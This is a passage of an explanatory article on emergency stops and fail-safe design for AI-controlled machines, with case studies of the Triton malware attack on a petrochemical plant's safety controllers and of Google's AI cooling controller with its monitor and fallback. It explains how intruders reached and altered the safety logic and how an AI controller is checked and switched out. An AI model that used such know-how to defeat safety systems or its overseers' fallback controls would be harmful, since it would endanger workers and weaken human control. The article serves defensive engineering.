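# Emergency stops and fail-safe design for AI-controlled machines during a combined cyber and safety incident

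## How machines are stopped, and what an attack changes

Industrial machines have equipment dedicated to stopping them, or otherwise making them harmless, when something goes wrong. The best-known example is the emergency stop, a function that a person starts with a single action, usually pressing a red button, and that overrides everything else the machine is doing. It is part of a wider practice called fail-safe design, in which engineers arrange the equipment so that a loss of power, signal or function moves it towards its safe state, the condition in which that particular machine can do no further harm. Engineers developed most of this practice to deal with broken parts and human mistakes.

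Artificial intelligence (AI) now adjusts valves and cooling plant, drives cars and moves robots. It does so through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment, which attackers can sometimes reach. In a combined incident, a suspected cyberattack and a physical hazard occur together and may share a cause. Staff then have to bring the machine to its safe state when they may be unable to trust its sensor readings, its commands or even its safety equipment. Several of the best-documented incidents involved no AI, but they are still relevant because an AI controller moves the same valves and motors as any other controller and depends on the same equipment to stop them.

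### From a command to a valve

Suppose an AI model manages a reactor in which two liquids combine and give off heat. The model calculates from the plant's data that the reactor can take more feed, so it outputs a new target flow, or set point, of 46 litres a minute instead of 40. The set point goes to the supervisory software, which collects readings from the whole site, displays them to operators and passes set points to the equipment. A local controller, usually a rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC), compares the set point with the flow meter's reading and computes how far the feed valve should open. An actuator, here a motor or an air-driven piston, turns the valve. The meter measures the new flow, and the PLC corrects again. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes such loops, which are sometimes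 nested and have cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

The control plane is the software, accounts and network links that carry a set point from the model to the programmable logic controller (PLC). In many plants the PLC will act on any well-formed set point from an expected source, so an intruder with the right account can issue the same commands as the model.

How much of this path uses AI today varies. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance with seven partner agencies. The guidance places predictive machine-learning models mostly in the operational layers, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and large language models mostly in the business systems above them. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment where no human is in the loop, and write that language models "almost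 certainly should not" make safety decisions for such plants.

Further down the path, protections act on the valve and the pump regardless of the model's commands. An interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks or forces an action when a set condition holds. In the reactor, it would keep the feed valve shut unless the stirrer is working, because unmixed feed can build up and then react all at once. HSE's *Control systems*, older guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends measuring torque to confirm that the stirrer is working, because a shaft that has lost its blades keeps turning.

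The safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves. When pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit, it closes its valve in the feed line, which engineers call a trip. A trip responds to an excursion that has already begun, and HSE says it should stay tripped until somebody resets it, unless the designer can justify otherwise. This differs from an interlock, which prevents a dangerous action and releases by itself once the condition clears.

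The emergency stop depends on a person at the feed pump pressing a button, which makes a heavy-duty switch called a contactor cut the power to the motor. HSE advises that trip signals should also normally act directly on the contactor, and it urges caution about motor controls that put programmable electronics in between.

None of these protections relies on the AI model. How well they resist an intruder depends on what they share with the control system. An interlock written into the same PLC that runs the feed valve is only as trustworthy as that PLC. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a range of SIS architectures. In an air-gapped plant, the safety network is physically separate. In an interfaced plant, it is separate except for a data link between the safety and control system controllers. In an integrated plant, both controllers are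 on the same network. Integration gives operators one view of the plant, but it also shortens an intruder's route from the control system to the safety system.

### Stop categories and safe states

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. This suits a light conveyor belt, which friction stops within moments, but a heavier machine may coast with nothing controlling its motion. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for the company's equipment, warns people to stay out of the machine's area until it stops coasting.

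A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. ABB's IRC5 industrial robot does this by default. According to the manual section *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the controller brakes the arm with the arm's own motors and removes power after about one second. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists this option for the company's robot arms, which can pause along their path with the drives still powered. A powered drive can move again, and *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for stops in the event of danger.

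A protective circuit also has to cope with losing its own power or cable. The usual solution is de-energise-to-trip. In normal operation, a small continuous current keeps a pilot valve open, which lets compressed air hold the main valve open against a spring. If the cable is cut, the fuse blows or the air supply fails, the spring closes the main valve. Sensor wiring often follows the same idea, with many instruments signalling their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps so that zero current always means a fault, not a low reading. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, notes that de-energise-to-trip is dominant industry practice but not a requirement of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. The drawback of this design is that a loose connector can cause a false trip, shutting down a plant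 that has nothing else wrong with it.

The designer still has to decide which way the spring pushes, and that depends on the safe state.

- For a saw, the safe state is a stationary blade, as soon as the brake can manage it.
- For the reactor it is a mixture of off and on. The feed must stop, but the coolant must keep flowing and the stirrer must keep turning until the reaction dies down.
- A moving car that simply lost power in the fast lane would be a new hazard. It has to keep its steering and brakes until it has stopped somewhere tolerable, in what regulators call a minimal risk condition.
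- A cooling system is usually safest running. Its water valve should therefore spring open on loss of signal, where the reactor's feed valve springs shut.

HSE draws the same line between passive actions, such as removing power, and active ones, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that halts the reaction. Active protection depends on electricity, air or water, so those supplies become part of the safety system and need backups of matching quality. Brightmine's *Lessons from Grangemouth* describes a power failure in 2000 at a Scottish refinery and chemical complex after excavation damaged an underground power cable. The local circuit-breaker should have isolated the fault, but someone had disabled it, and other breakers tripped instead. The refinery and chemical plants went into emergency shutdown. The utility plants lost power to their main cooling-water pumps, and steam failed.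 Without steam, the site could not maintain its flare, which burns off surplus gas, so staff had to shut down further areas. Nobody was hurt, but even without an attacker, the loss of power caused a chain of further shutdowns that people had to manage.

### How reliable a protection has to be

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly when needed. The basic standard, IEC 61508, grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Functions that act no more than about once a year are graded by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the protection fails to act when needed. In the probability bands published by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, each level is ten times stricter than the one before.

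| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | fails less than once in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | fails less than once in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | fails less than once in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | fails less than once in 10,000 demands |

Human operators rate poorly on this scale. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training. HSE also gives ordinary control systems little credit, accepting no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years. In the same guidance, it describes the use of a learning system for direct process control as "novel". That description is dated, but CISA and ASD's ACSC still warn that AI systems may not meet the safety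 standards that OT demands. Their warning is a good reason to keep the model outside the protective layer and to design that layer as if the model could output anything.

A shut-off valve can jam without anyone noticing. If λ is its rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests, its average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. With one such failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), that probability is 0.0044, which is within SIL 2. If two of these valves are in the same pipe, either one can stop the flow. If they fail independently, the average probability that both fail on demand is about (λT)²/3, or 0.000026.

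Real pairs of valves share an air supply, a maintenance crew and perhaps a bad batch of seals. When one cause defeats several protections, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If only 5 per cent of failures hit both valves together, these shared failures contribute 0.05 × 0.0044, or 0.00022, which is more than eight times the contribution from independent failures. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of workshop slides, explains the standard's simplified formulas and how common causes and imperfect tests affect the result. The formulas quantify only random hardware failure. For design errors and software faults, the standard prescribes working methods instead, because engineers have no failure rates to look up for such mistakes.

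### What the emergency stop is for

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the rules for emergency stops on machines. A single human action must trigger the stop. The function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protections, such as those that free trapped people or put out fires. After a stop, no start command may work on the stopped equipment until a person deliberately resets the device, and the reset itself must not start the machine. The stop must be category 0 or category 1.

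ISO wants a person to be able to press the emergency stop button without weighing the consequences. That is easy to arrange on a saw, but if a machine can topple, spill or overheat, the designer has to think through the consequences beforehand and make the button trigger the right braking or shutdown sequence. ISO also lets designers divide linked machinery into separate "spans of control" where stopping everything together could create additional hazards, provided that people can tell what each button stops. The standard does not cover machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce.

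ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards and other safety functions. A guard keeps the hand away from the blade, but the button works only after somebody notices the danger, is within reach and chooses to press it. Perez describes a case from February 2026 in which a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area transit station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone used the stop within about two minutes.

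The European Union's AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. A stop icon on a supervisory screen may satisfy this wording. But if the icon's command travels over the control plane like other commands, an intruder there may be able to block it, which makes the icon a much weaker safeguard than a hard-wired contactor.

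### What an attack changes

The reliability figures above are based on parts failing at random and mostly one at a time. An attacker can choose when parts fail and make several fail together. In the paired-valve example, 5 per cent of failures affected both valves. If an intruder controls whatever commands both valves, that share is effectively 100 per cent, and the second valve adds no protection. NIST notes that designers usually build supervisory systems with significant redundancy, but that this may not be enough against a malicious attack.

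Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a common method for deciding how reliable an SIS must be, shows how large the effect can be. It multiplies the frequency of a fault by the probability that each safeguard fails. Say the control system lets pressure climb dangerously once in ten years, the operator mishandles the alarm one time in ten, the SIS fails one time in a hundred, and so does a mechanical relief valve. The vessel then ruptures about once in a million years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year). *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that the existing method sets the probability of a security failure to zero. Suppose an intruder raises the pressure deliberately, feeds the operator a normal reading and disables an SIS on the same network. Only the relief valve is left, and one such attack in a hundred ends in a rupture. *Cyber LOPA* includes attacks in the calculation, so a designer can no longer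 settle the reliability of the SIS separately from its security. The weakness of this approach is that any estimate of how often somebody will attack a given plant is far less reliable than the failure records for valves.

NIST lists two reasons an attacker might send inaccurate information to operators: to disguise unauthorised changes, or to provoke the operators into doing something harmful themselves. An AI controller that computes its commands from the same false readings will also go wrong. De-energise-to-trip protects against a missing signal, but a compromised instrument can keep sending a normal 12 milliamps while the vessel overheats. The remedy is to check the readings against a source the intruder has not reached. HSE recommends comparing the safety system's measurements with the control system's, and CISA and ASD's ACSC want staff trained to check AI outputs against other sensors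 and what they can see and hear themselves.

Attackers may target the stopping equipment itself. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. NIST advises keeping the physical key on safety controllers in the "Run" position except during programming. An attacker may also want to trigger a stop, and a fail-safe plant is easy to trip by design. *Safety Graph* (2026) shows that even a correct response can open new paths for an attack, through diagnostic connections and maintenance modes. There may also be little time to respond. *RISK* (2026) deals with plants where an attack can make recovery impossible before the detection alarm sounds.

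Often nobody can tell at first whether there is an attacker. In their survey of safety in robots and vehicles, *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that safety engineers traditionally deal with random faults and security engineers with deliberate acts. Their counterexample is a laser-based distance sensor, which can misread the road in the same way whether the cause is a hostile laser pulse or an unlucky reflection. The car needs to avoid the collision in either case, so the first physical response should not wait until the cause is known. The restart should wait, because replacing a broken sensor fixes a random fault, but an intruder who is still in the network can corrupt the replacement.

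### Four decisions

A combined incident forces four decisions on the people in charge: what to stop, what to disconnect, who decides, and whom to tell.

An emergency stop may need to cover one pump, a whole site or every vehicle in a fleet, and operators need the means to carry it out. HSE's *Emergency Isolation* cites a fire at the Associated Octel Company that escalated rapidly because workers could not safely reach the hand-operated valves while the leak continued. Remotely operated valves would have let them shut it off. In a combined incident, though, a remote valve is only as reliable as the link that commands it. For AI systems, the means to stop are often missing. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained, no stop occurred. Where the harm was physical and a stop was possible but did not occur, the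 missing element was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. A database of harms will over-represent systems that nobody stopped in time, so the finding about what was missing is more useful than the percentage.

Disconnecting a machine is separate from stopping it. Isolation means deliberately cutting network links. It shuts out false commands and lets equipment run or stop without outside control, but it also cuts off remote experts, the supervisory screens and quite possibly the AI model. NIST recommends designing systems to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual operation. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. A simpler, well-understood controller that takes over in this way is called a fallback controller. The agencies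 add that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need at that moment, so the fallback depends partly on training.

In immediate danger, whoever is nearest may press the emergency stop. Larger stops, isolation and restarts require knowledge that one person seldom has. A process engineer knows whether the reactor can survive losing its network, and a security analyst knows whether the intruder is likely to return. This is the argument for requiring both to approve such decisions, especially a restart.

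Staff may have to notify emergency services, equipment vendors, other sites that run the same controllers, and separate regulators for cybersecurity and physical safety, who may want different facts on different timetables. Some reports will be due before the cause is known, so staff have to keep a record during the incident of what they stopped, what they disconnected and what the instruments showed, before restoring systems overwrites the evidence.

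## Triton: malware in a plant's safety controllers, 2017

In 2017, intruders loaded malware, now usually called Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were part of the plant's safety instrumented system (SIS). *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, describes Triton as the first publicly known malware to target such a system. AI played no part in the attack, but anyone who lets an AI model run a chemical process relies on the same kind of SIS to catch the model's mistakes.

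### Two shutdowns

The investigators did not name the plant in their reports. E&E News identified it as Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea coast, relying partly on unpublished documents and anonymous sources. The later US indictment does not name the refinery either, although Hart Energy reports that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) also names Petro Rabigh, but the laboratory compiled its case study from public reports, so the study does not independently confirm the press account.

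Accounts also differ on how long the intruders had been inside. Mandiant, the firm that investigated the attack, found that they spent almost a year in the plant's networks before reaching the SIS engineering workstation, which engineers use to program the safety controllers (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*). US prosecutors date the hacking from May 2017. Both can be right if the charges cover only the last part of the intrusion.

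The first shutdown came on Friday 2 June, according to Idaho National Laboratory, or on a Saturday during Ramadan, according to E&E News. One safety controller tripped and halted production, in part of the complex according to E&E News. The plant called in specialists from Schneider Electric, the French company that makes the Triconex controllers. They tested the controller on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, E&E News reports. Idaho National Laboratory writes that they attributed the trip to a mechanical failure and that the plant restarted after a week.

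Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that prosecutors give a different account of the same trip. They allege that the intruders had installed an early version of Triton on a controller that protected the plant's burners and sulphur recovery, and that the controller's own checks shut the refinery down within minutes.

The June diagnosis is understandable, because a hardware fault is the most likely explanation when one controller misbehaves and everything else looks normal, and the specialists' job was to find one. But they seem to have found no fault that accounted for the trip. When neither the process nor the hardware explains a trip, process engineers and security staff have good reason to investigate together. The plant restarted instead, which gave the intruders two more months. Idaho National Laboratory counts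 41 traces that the intrusion could have left before the August shutdown and rates 14 of them as relatively easy to notice. It estimates that the plant could have understood the attack in under ten days if staff had followed these up, though such traces are much easier to spot afterwards.

The second shutdown began at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August. E&E News writes that control room engineers saw nothing out of the ordinary on their screens or on the plant floor. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) states that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, several safety controllers detected it, and the facility automatically entered a safe state. Idaho National Laboratory and E&E News both report that six controllers were infected.

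The reported cost is less certain. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown lasting ten days and about $938,000 in lost revenue. E&E News puts the company's annual sales at more than $9 billion, or roughly $1 million an hour, so the loss estimate either is far too low or covers only a small part of the complex.

### Discovery and attribution

According to E&E News, engineers who looked beyond the controllers after the August shutdown found unusual traffic between the corporate network and operational workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 per cent of the plant, then found the Triton files. The team could not at first rule out an insider. It also found other malware that it could not fully remove, so the plant hired FireEye, Mandiant's parent company at the time.

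The intruders stayed after the plant discovered them. E&E News reports that they deleted traces of Triton and then found a way to capture login codes after the security team reset passwords and added a second login step. The FBI adds that they later broke into a file server to learn how the facility had responded to the incident. Plants should therefore keep their response plans and incident records where an intruder in the office network cannot read them.

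FireEye published its first analysis in December 2017. Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* quotes FireEye's conclusion, held with "moderate confidence", that the attacker accidentally stopped production while preparing a way to physically damage the plant. Despite the article's headline, neither FireEye nor Dragos had attributed the malware to anyone. In October 2018, FireEye linked the intrusion with high confidence to TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute in Moscow, but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware.

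The US government has since made the same attribution. In March 2022, it unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of the institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to disable the safety systems while the plant appeared to operate normally, and that the malware accidentally caused two emergency shutdowns. The department notes that an indictment is only an allegation.

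It is harder to establish what the intruders would have done next. Miller and colleagues found that the intruders had a foothold in the plant's control system but did not tamper with the process. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of Triton under another name, explains that a safety system does not run the process, so disabling it causes no accident while the process behaves correctly. The danger comes when something also upsets the process, such as a second piece of malware, a stuck valve, or a bad set point from an AI model. Until then, the operators might not know that they had lost their protection.

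### Three processors and one false program

The Triconex controller contains three processor modules that run the same program. According to Dragos, each module calculates the outputs on every cycle, and the three vote. If one module's result differs from the other two, the controller treats that module as faulty and takes it out of service. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting.

The voting works very well against random faults. Suppose each module has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the wrong answer when the plant needs a trip, and the modules fail independently. A wrong decision requires at least two wrong modules, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. The voting also prevents many false trips, because one faulty module cannot stop the plant.

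Now suppose that the controller should close the feed valve at 20 bar, and an intruder changes the limit to 200 bar in the program that all three modules run. When the pressure reaches 25 bar, each module reads it correctly, compares it with the altered limit and votes to leave the valve open. Voting can only detect a disagreement between modules, so the error goes undetected, and adding a fourth or fifth module with the same program would not help.

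Redundancy helped at the Saudi plant, though largely by luck. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the controllers shut down after the program code failed a validation check between the redundant processors. The malware had introduced a discrepancy, and the controllers responded by stopping the plant. An ordinary fault can cause a similar response. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that tripped when only one of its three controllers failed. Two-out-of-three voting keeps a plant running through a single fault only while the remaining controllers stay synchronised and can communicate reliably. Otherwise, the system stops production to preserve safety.

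Better-written malware might have passed the validation check. ICS-CERT warned in December 2017 that defenders should assume the authors had fixed the bugs.

As with false sensor readings, the remedy is an independent check. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) describes a similar problem at a dam, where an attacker suppresses the high-water alarm while feeding the gate controller a false low reading, so the gates stay closed as the water rises. A second level sensor does not help if it shares a network segment with the first. The paper calls for physically separate communication paths and verification that does not depend on the main control loop's infrastructure. For a safety controller, that could mean comparing its program with an approved offline copy. Dragos suggests that executives ask whether their staff could confirm that nobody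 has modified the SIS.

### What the key was for

Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch. ICS-CERT explains that nobody can load a new program while the key is in the RUN or REMOTE position. To change the program, an engineer has to go to the cabinet and turn the key to PROGRAM. A remote intruder therefore can't change the safety logic unless someone has turned the key.

At the Saudi plant, some controllers had the key set to PROGRAM. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only those controllers, and ICS-CERT's government advisory, *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, confirms that the malware needed this setting to deploy its payload. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that Triton used no inherent vulnerability in the product. SecurityWeek later reported that Schneider Electric had found one in older versions, but the company maintained that the attack would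 have failed if the plant had followed recommended practice. Schneider had an interest in making this claim, but the advisory's finding about the key supports it.

ICS-CERT acknowledges that plants may have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, and even if staff are told to leave the key in RUN, somebody will eventually forget to turn it back. The FBI therefore recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller is in PROGRAM, along with formal procedures for changing the key position and regular audits of the keys. A lamp wired directly to the switch would also help, since an intruder who controls the operators' screens may be able to hide the alarm.

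The key also doesn't check the new program. If an engineer turns it for a legitimate update and the workstation carries malware, the malware can load the false program during the same session.

### One attack in the layer calculation

Layer of protection analysis can multiply failure probabilities only because it assumes the protections fail independently. If a dangerous pressure rise occurs 0.1 times a year, the operators fail to correct it 1 time in 10, and the SIS fails 5 times in 1,000, the plant has 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 accidents a year, or one every 20,000 years.

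An attack could also create the pressure rise, deceive the operators and disable the SIS. If such an attack succeeds once in 1,000 years, the designer cannot multiply that frequency by 0.1 and 0.005, because the attack has already defeated both layers. Such attacks therefore add 0.001 accidents a year, making the total 21 times what it was.

| Case | Accidents a year from ordinary failures | Accidents a year from attack | Total a year | About one in |
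|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| With attack | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.00105 | 950 years |
| With attack, and an SIS ten times as reliable | 0.000005 | 0.001 | 0.001005 | 1,000 years |
| With attack, original SIS and a relief valve | 0.0000005 | 0.00001 | 0.0000105 | 95,000 years |

Making the SIS hardware ten times as reliable cuts the total by only about 4 per cent. A mechanical relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 cuts the total a hundredfold, because an intruder cannot reprogram it. This assumes that the valve can release gas fast enough whatever the attacker does to the process.

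One attack in 1,000 years is only an illustrative figure, but attacks would have to succeed less than once in 200,000 years to add less than a tenth to the original accident rate. That assumption would be hard to defend for a safety system that an intruder can reach from the office network.

*Cyber LOPA* turns this reasoning into a design limit. In a simplified version, let *p* be the probability that the SIS fails on demand, *a* the yearly frequency of accidents caused by attacks, and *T* the highest accident frequency the company will accept. The SIS faces 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 demands a year, so the design must satisfy 0.01*p* + *a* ≤ *T*, which means *p* ≤ (*T* − *a*)/0.01. If *T* is 0.0001 and there are no attacks, *p* can be as high as 0.01. If attacks cause 0.00005 accidents a year, *p* can be at most 0.005. If they cause 0.0001, even an SIS that never fails only just meets the limit. Above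 that point, the company has to improve its security or add a protection that the attack cannot defeat.

The full formula distinguishes an attacker who reaches the SIS directly from one who reaches it through the control system. For a testbed at Qatar University, the researchers estimated that a direct attack had a probability of about 0.033 of compromising the control system. If the probability for the SIS were 0.01 and the two events were independent, the probability of losing both would be 0.00033. But if an intruder who already held the control system could cross a data link into the SIS three times in ten, the probability of losing both would be about 0.010, roughly thirty times higher. The researchers acknowledge that no agreed data exist for such probabilities. The comparison is more useful than the individual figures because it shows how much one link can matter.

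### Keeping the safety system separate

The workstation that the intruders took over at the Saudi plant belonged to the control system and was also connected to the safety controllers, according to Dark Reading. The first design rule is therefore to give the safety controllers their own network and their own engineering station. The FBI recommends never connecting that station to any other network and scanning every disc or USB drive before use. Other rules follow from the case and the calculation:

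- Some trips should be hardwired. A pressure switch can cut the power to a shut-off valve directly, so that the valve closes whatever program the safety controller is running.
- The plant should have mechanical relief wherever the process allows it. Relief valves work against excess pressure, but they do not stop a toxic leak, and the gas they release has to go somewhere safe, such as a flare.
- The key position should raise an alarm, and staff should treat an unexpected alarm as a possible attack.
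- An AI controller should have no write path to the SIS. It may need to know how close the process is to a trip, but it should never be able to change a limit, bypass a trip or reset one.

The last rule matters because an AI model that maximises output will tend to run the plant close to its limits. If it can also change those limits, a single error or stolen account can both create the hazard and remove the protection. A unidirectional gateway, which lets data travel only one way, can enforce the rule. The FBI recommends one for any application that needs data from the SIS, and the AI model can be treated as such an application.

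According to *Cyber LOPA*, IEC 61511 strongly recommends complete separation of the control and safety systems, including their sensors, computers, valves and utilities such as power supplies. In practice, a data link often still connects the two systems. The standard's 2016 edition also requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that is resilient to the risks identified.

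IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, calls for plants to divide their equipment into zones with common security needs and to control the links, or conduits, between them. Its part on risk assessment requires a separate zone for safety equipment, but the separation can be physical or logical, for example through a firewall. If a plant cannot separate safety equipment from the rest, it must treat the whole combined zone as safety-related. ICS-CERT notes that a newer version of the Triconex controller complies with IEC 62443. That is an improvement, but a plant can still connect a compliant controller unsafely or fail to turn its key back to RUN.

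Many companies nevertheless integrate the two systems. Dragos lists several reasons, including shared wiring and support, lower costs and the ability to show safety data on the operators' ordinary screens. The extra data also help with diagnostics, because a difference between a safety sensor and a control sensor can reveal that one of them is drifting. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* reports that separate architectures are in decline, partly because equipment from different vendors is difficult to link. Some plants have gone beyond a shared network to a "common" architecture, in which one controller performs both the control and the safety functions.

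Most of the diagnostic benefits of connecting control and safety systems require only reading data. Operators can see the safety sensors, and software can compare them with the control sensors, without being able to send commands back. Dragos describes plants that put the safety controllers and their engineering station behind a read-only firewall. The main inconvenience is that an engineer has to walk to the station to change the safety program, which should happen much less often than changes to the control system. The company still has to pay for two sets of equipment and the skills to maintain them, but it keeps most of the useful data. If control and safety share one architecture, there is no boundary between them at which to install the firewall.

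## Google's cooling AI: checking an AI controller and switching it out

A safety instrumented system (SIS) acts only once the process reaches a limit. If an AI controller starts to misbehave, operators would rather replace it with something simpler before then. A well-known early example of this approach is the data-centre cooling system that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced in August 2018. Its designers described safeguards against the model's own mistakes. How well those safeguards would work against an attacker is a separate question.

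### The 2018 controller

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which chillers, pumps, fans and cooling towers then remove. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built an AI system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators entered the settings themselves. The operators found that this took too much effort, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The 2018 version therefore controlled the equipment directly, in a cycle that repeated every five minutes:

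1. The system took a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors and sent it to Google's cloud.
2. Neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
3. The software discarded any combination that broke a safety constraint or had a low confidence score, then chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them.

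*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains how the confidence check worked in a later system with a similar algorithm. The researchers trained several neural networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and treated disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. Suppose the chilled water must stay below 7 °C, and the networks' predictions for one combination average 6.5 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. If the software adds two standard deviations as a precaution, it gets 7.3 °C and discards that combination.

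The later system scored about 100,000 combinations per cycle and had to choose one within a minute. It had 59 constraints on the settings, which software can enforce exactly, and 24 on future sensor readings, which software can enforce only as well as it can predict those readings. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that the sensor constraints would be met, which is a good reason to have protections outside the model.

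At Google, those protections included continuous monitoring and an automatic failover to a "neutral state" if the AI broke a safety constraint. The transfer was gradual, to avoid sudden changes to the plant. Operators could also switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time. Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state or say how long the transfer took.

The local check in step 4 blocks forbidden settings, but a permitted setting can still be wrong for the conditions. A fan speed of 40 per cent might suit a quiet night but be far too low when the servers are busy. An intruder who controlled the model could choose the worst permitted combination. The range of permitted settings therefore limits how much damage the model can do. Google kept that range narrow at first and accepted smaller energy savings. The savings still grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per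 cent nine months later.

### AI cooling control by 2026

It is unclear how widely Google uses the controller today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a deployment across Google's global fleet from 2016, but Gamble and Gao date direct control to 2018 and mention only "multiple" data centres. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used 9 watts for cooling and other overheads for every 100 watts of computing. That average reflects all of Google's efficiency measures, so it does not show how much the AI contributed.

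Other operators have also used this approach. Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, tested an AI controller at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. In each three-month trial, they alternated daily between the AI and Trane's conventional rules. The cooling systems used 9 per cent less energy under the AI at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The building management system could modify unsafe commands, and the team adapted it to switch safely between the two controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI handed control back whenever it had no safe action available.

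Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports growing use of AI for data-centre cooling but warns that published savings are not always comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent in one production data centre. However, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) reports that production-scale data centres are still at an early stage of using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the results of its actions.

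Some of the most ambitious current uses of AI cooling control involve liquid cooling for AI chips. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for data centres, announced work on production NVIDIA systems with the operators CoreWeave and Applied Digital. It had already put AI agents on the coolant units of a 100-megawatt cluster. By the company's own figures, temperature overshoots there fell from 3–5 °C to less than 0.5 °C.

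Other operators give AI less authority. In October 2026, Aligned Data Centers began deploying another Phaidra product, Prism, which looks for early signs of faults and advises staff. Salivio (2026) reports in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that Prism has read-only access, so it cannot change settings. The Japanese companies NTT Data and Daikin planned to begin a trial of dynamic AI cooling control in July, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

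A cautious route to direct control begins with shadow mode, in which the AI receives live data but its commands are logged instead of being sent to the equipment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooling controllers, recommends this stage before a phased introduction. In *From Data to Valves* (2026), Ali, Rehman and colleagues have reached it with a controller for the chilled-water valves of 104 hotel cooling units, but they acknowledge that the controller has not yet demonstrated energy savings or better comfort in a real building. Shadow mode cannot test the switch back to conventional control, because the AI never has control. Staff have to test that switch separately, preferably at full load.

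### A monitor and a fallback controller

Engineers call this general arrangement Simplex, or runtime assurance. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The design has three parts:

- The high-performance controller normally runs the plant. It may be an AI model, and nobody needs to prove that it is safe.
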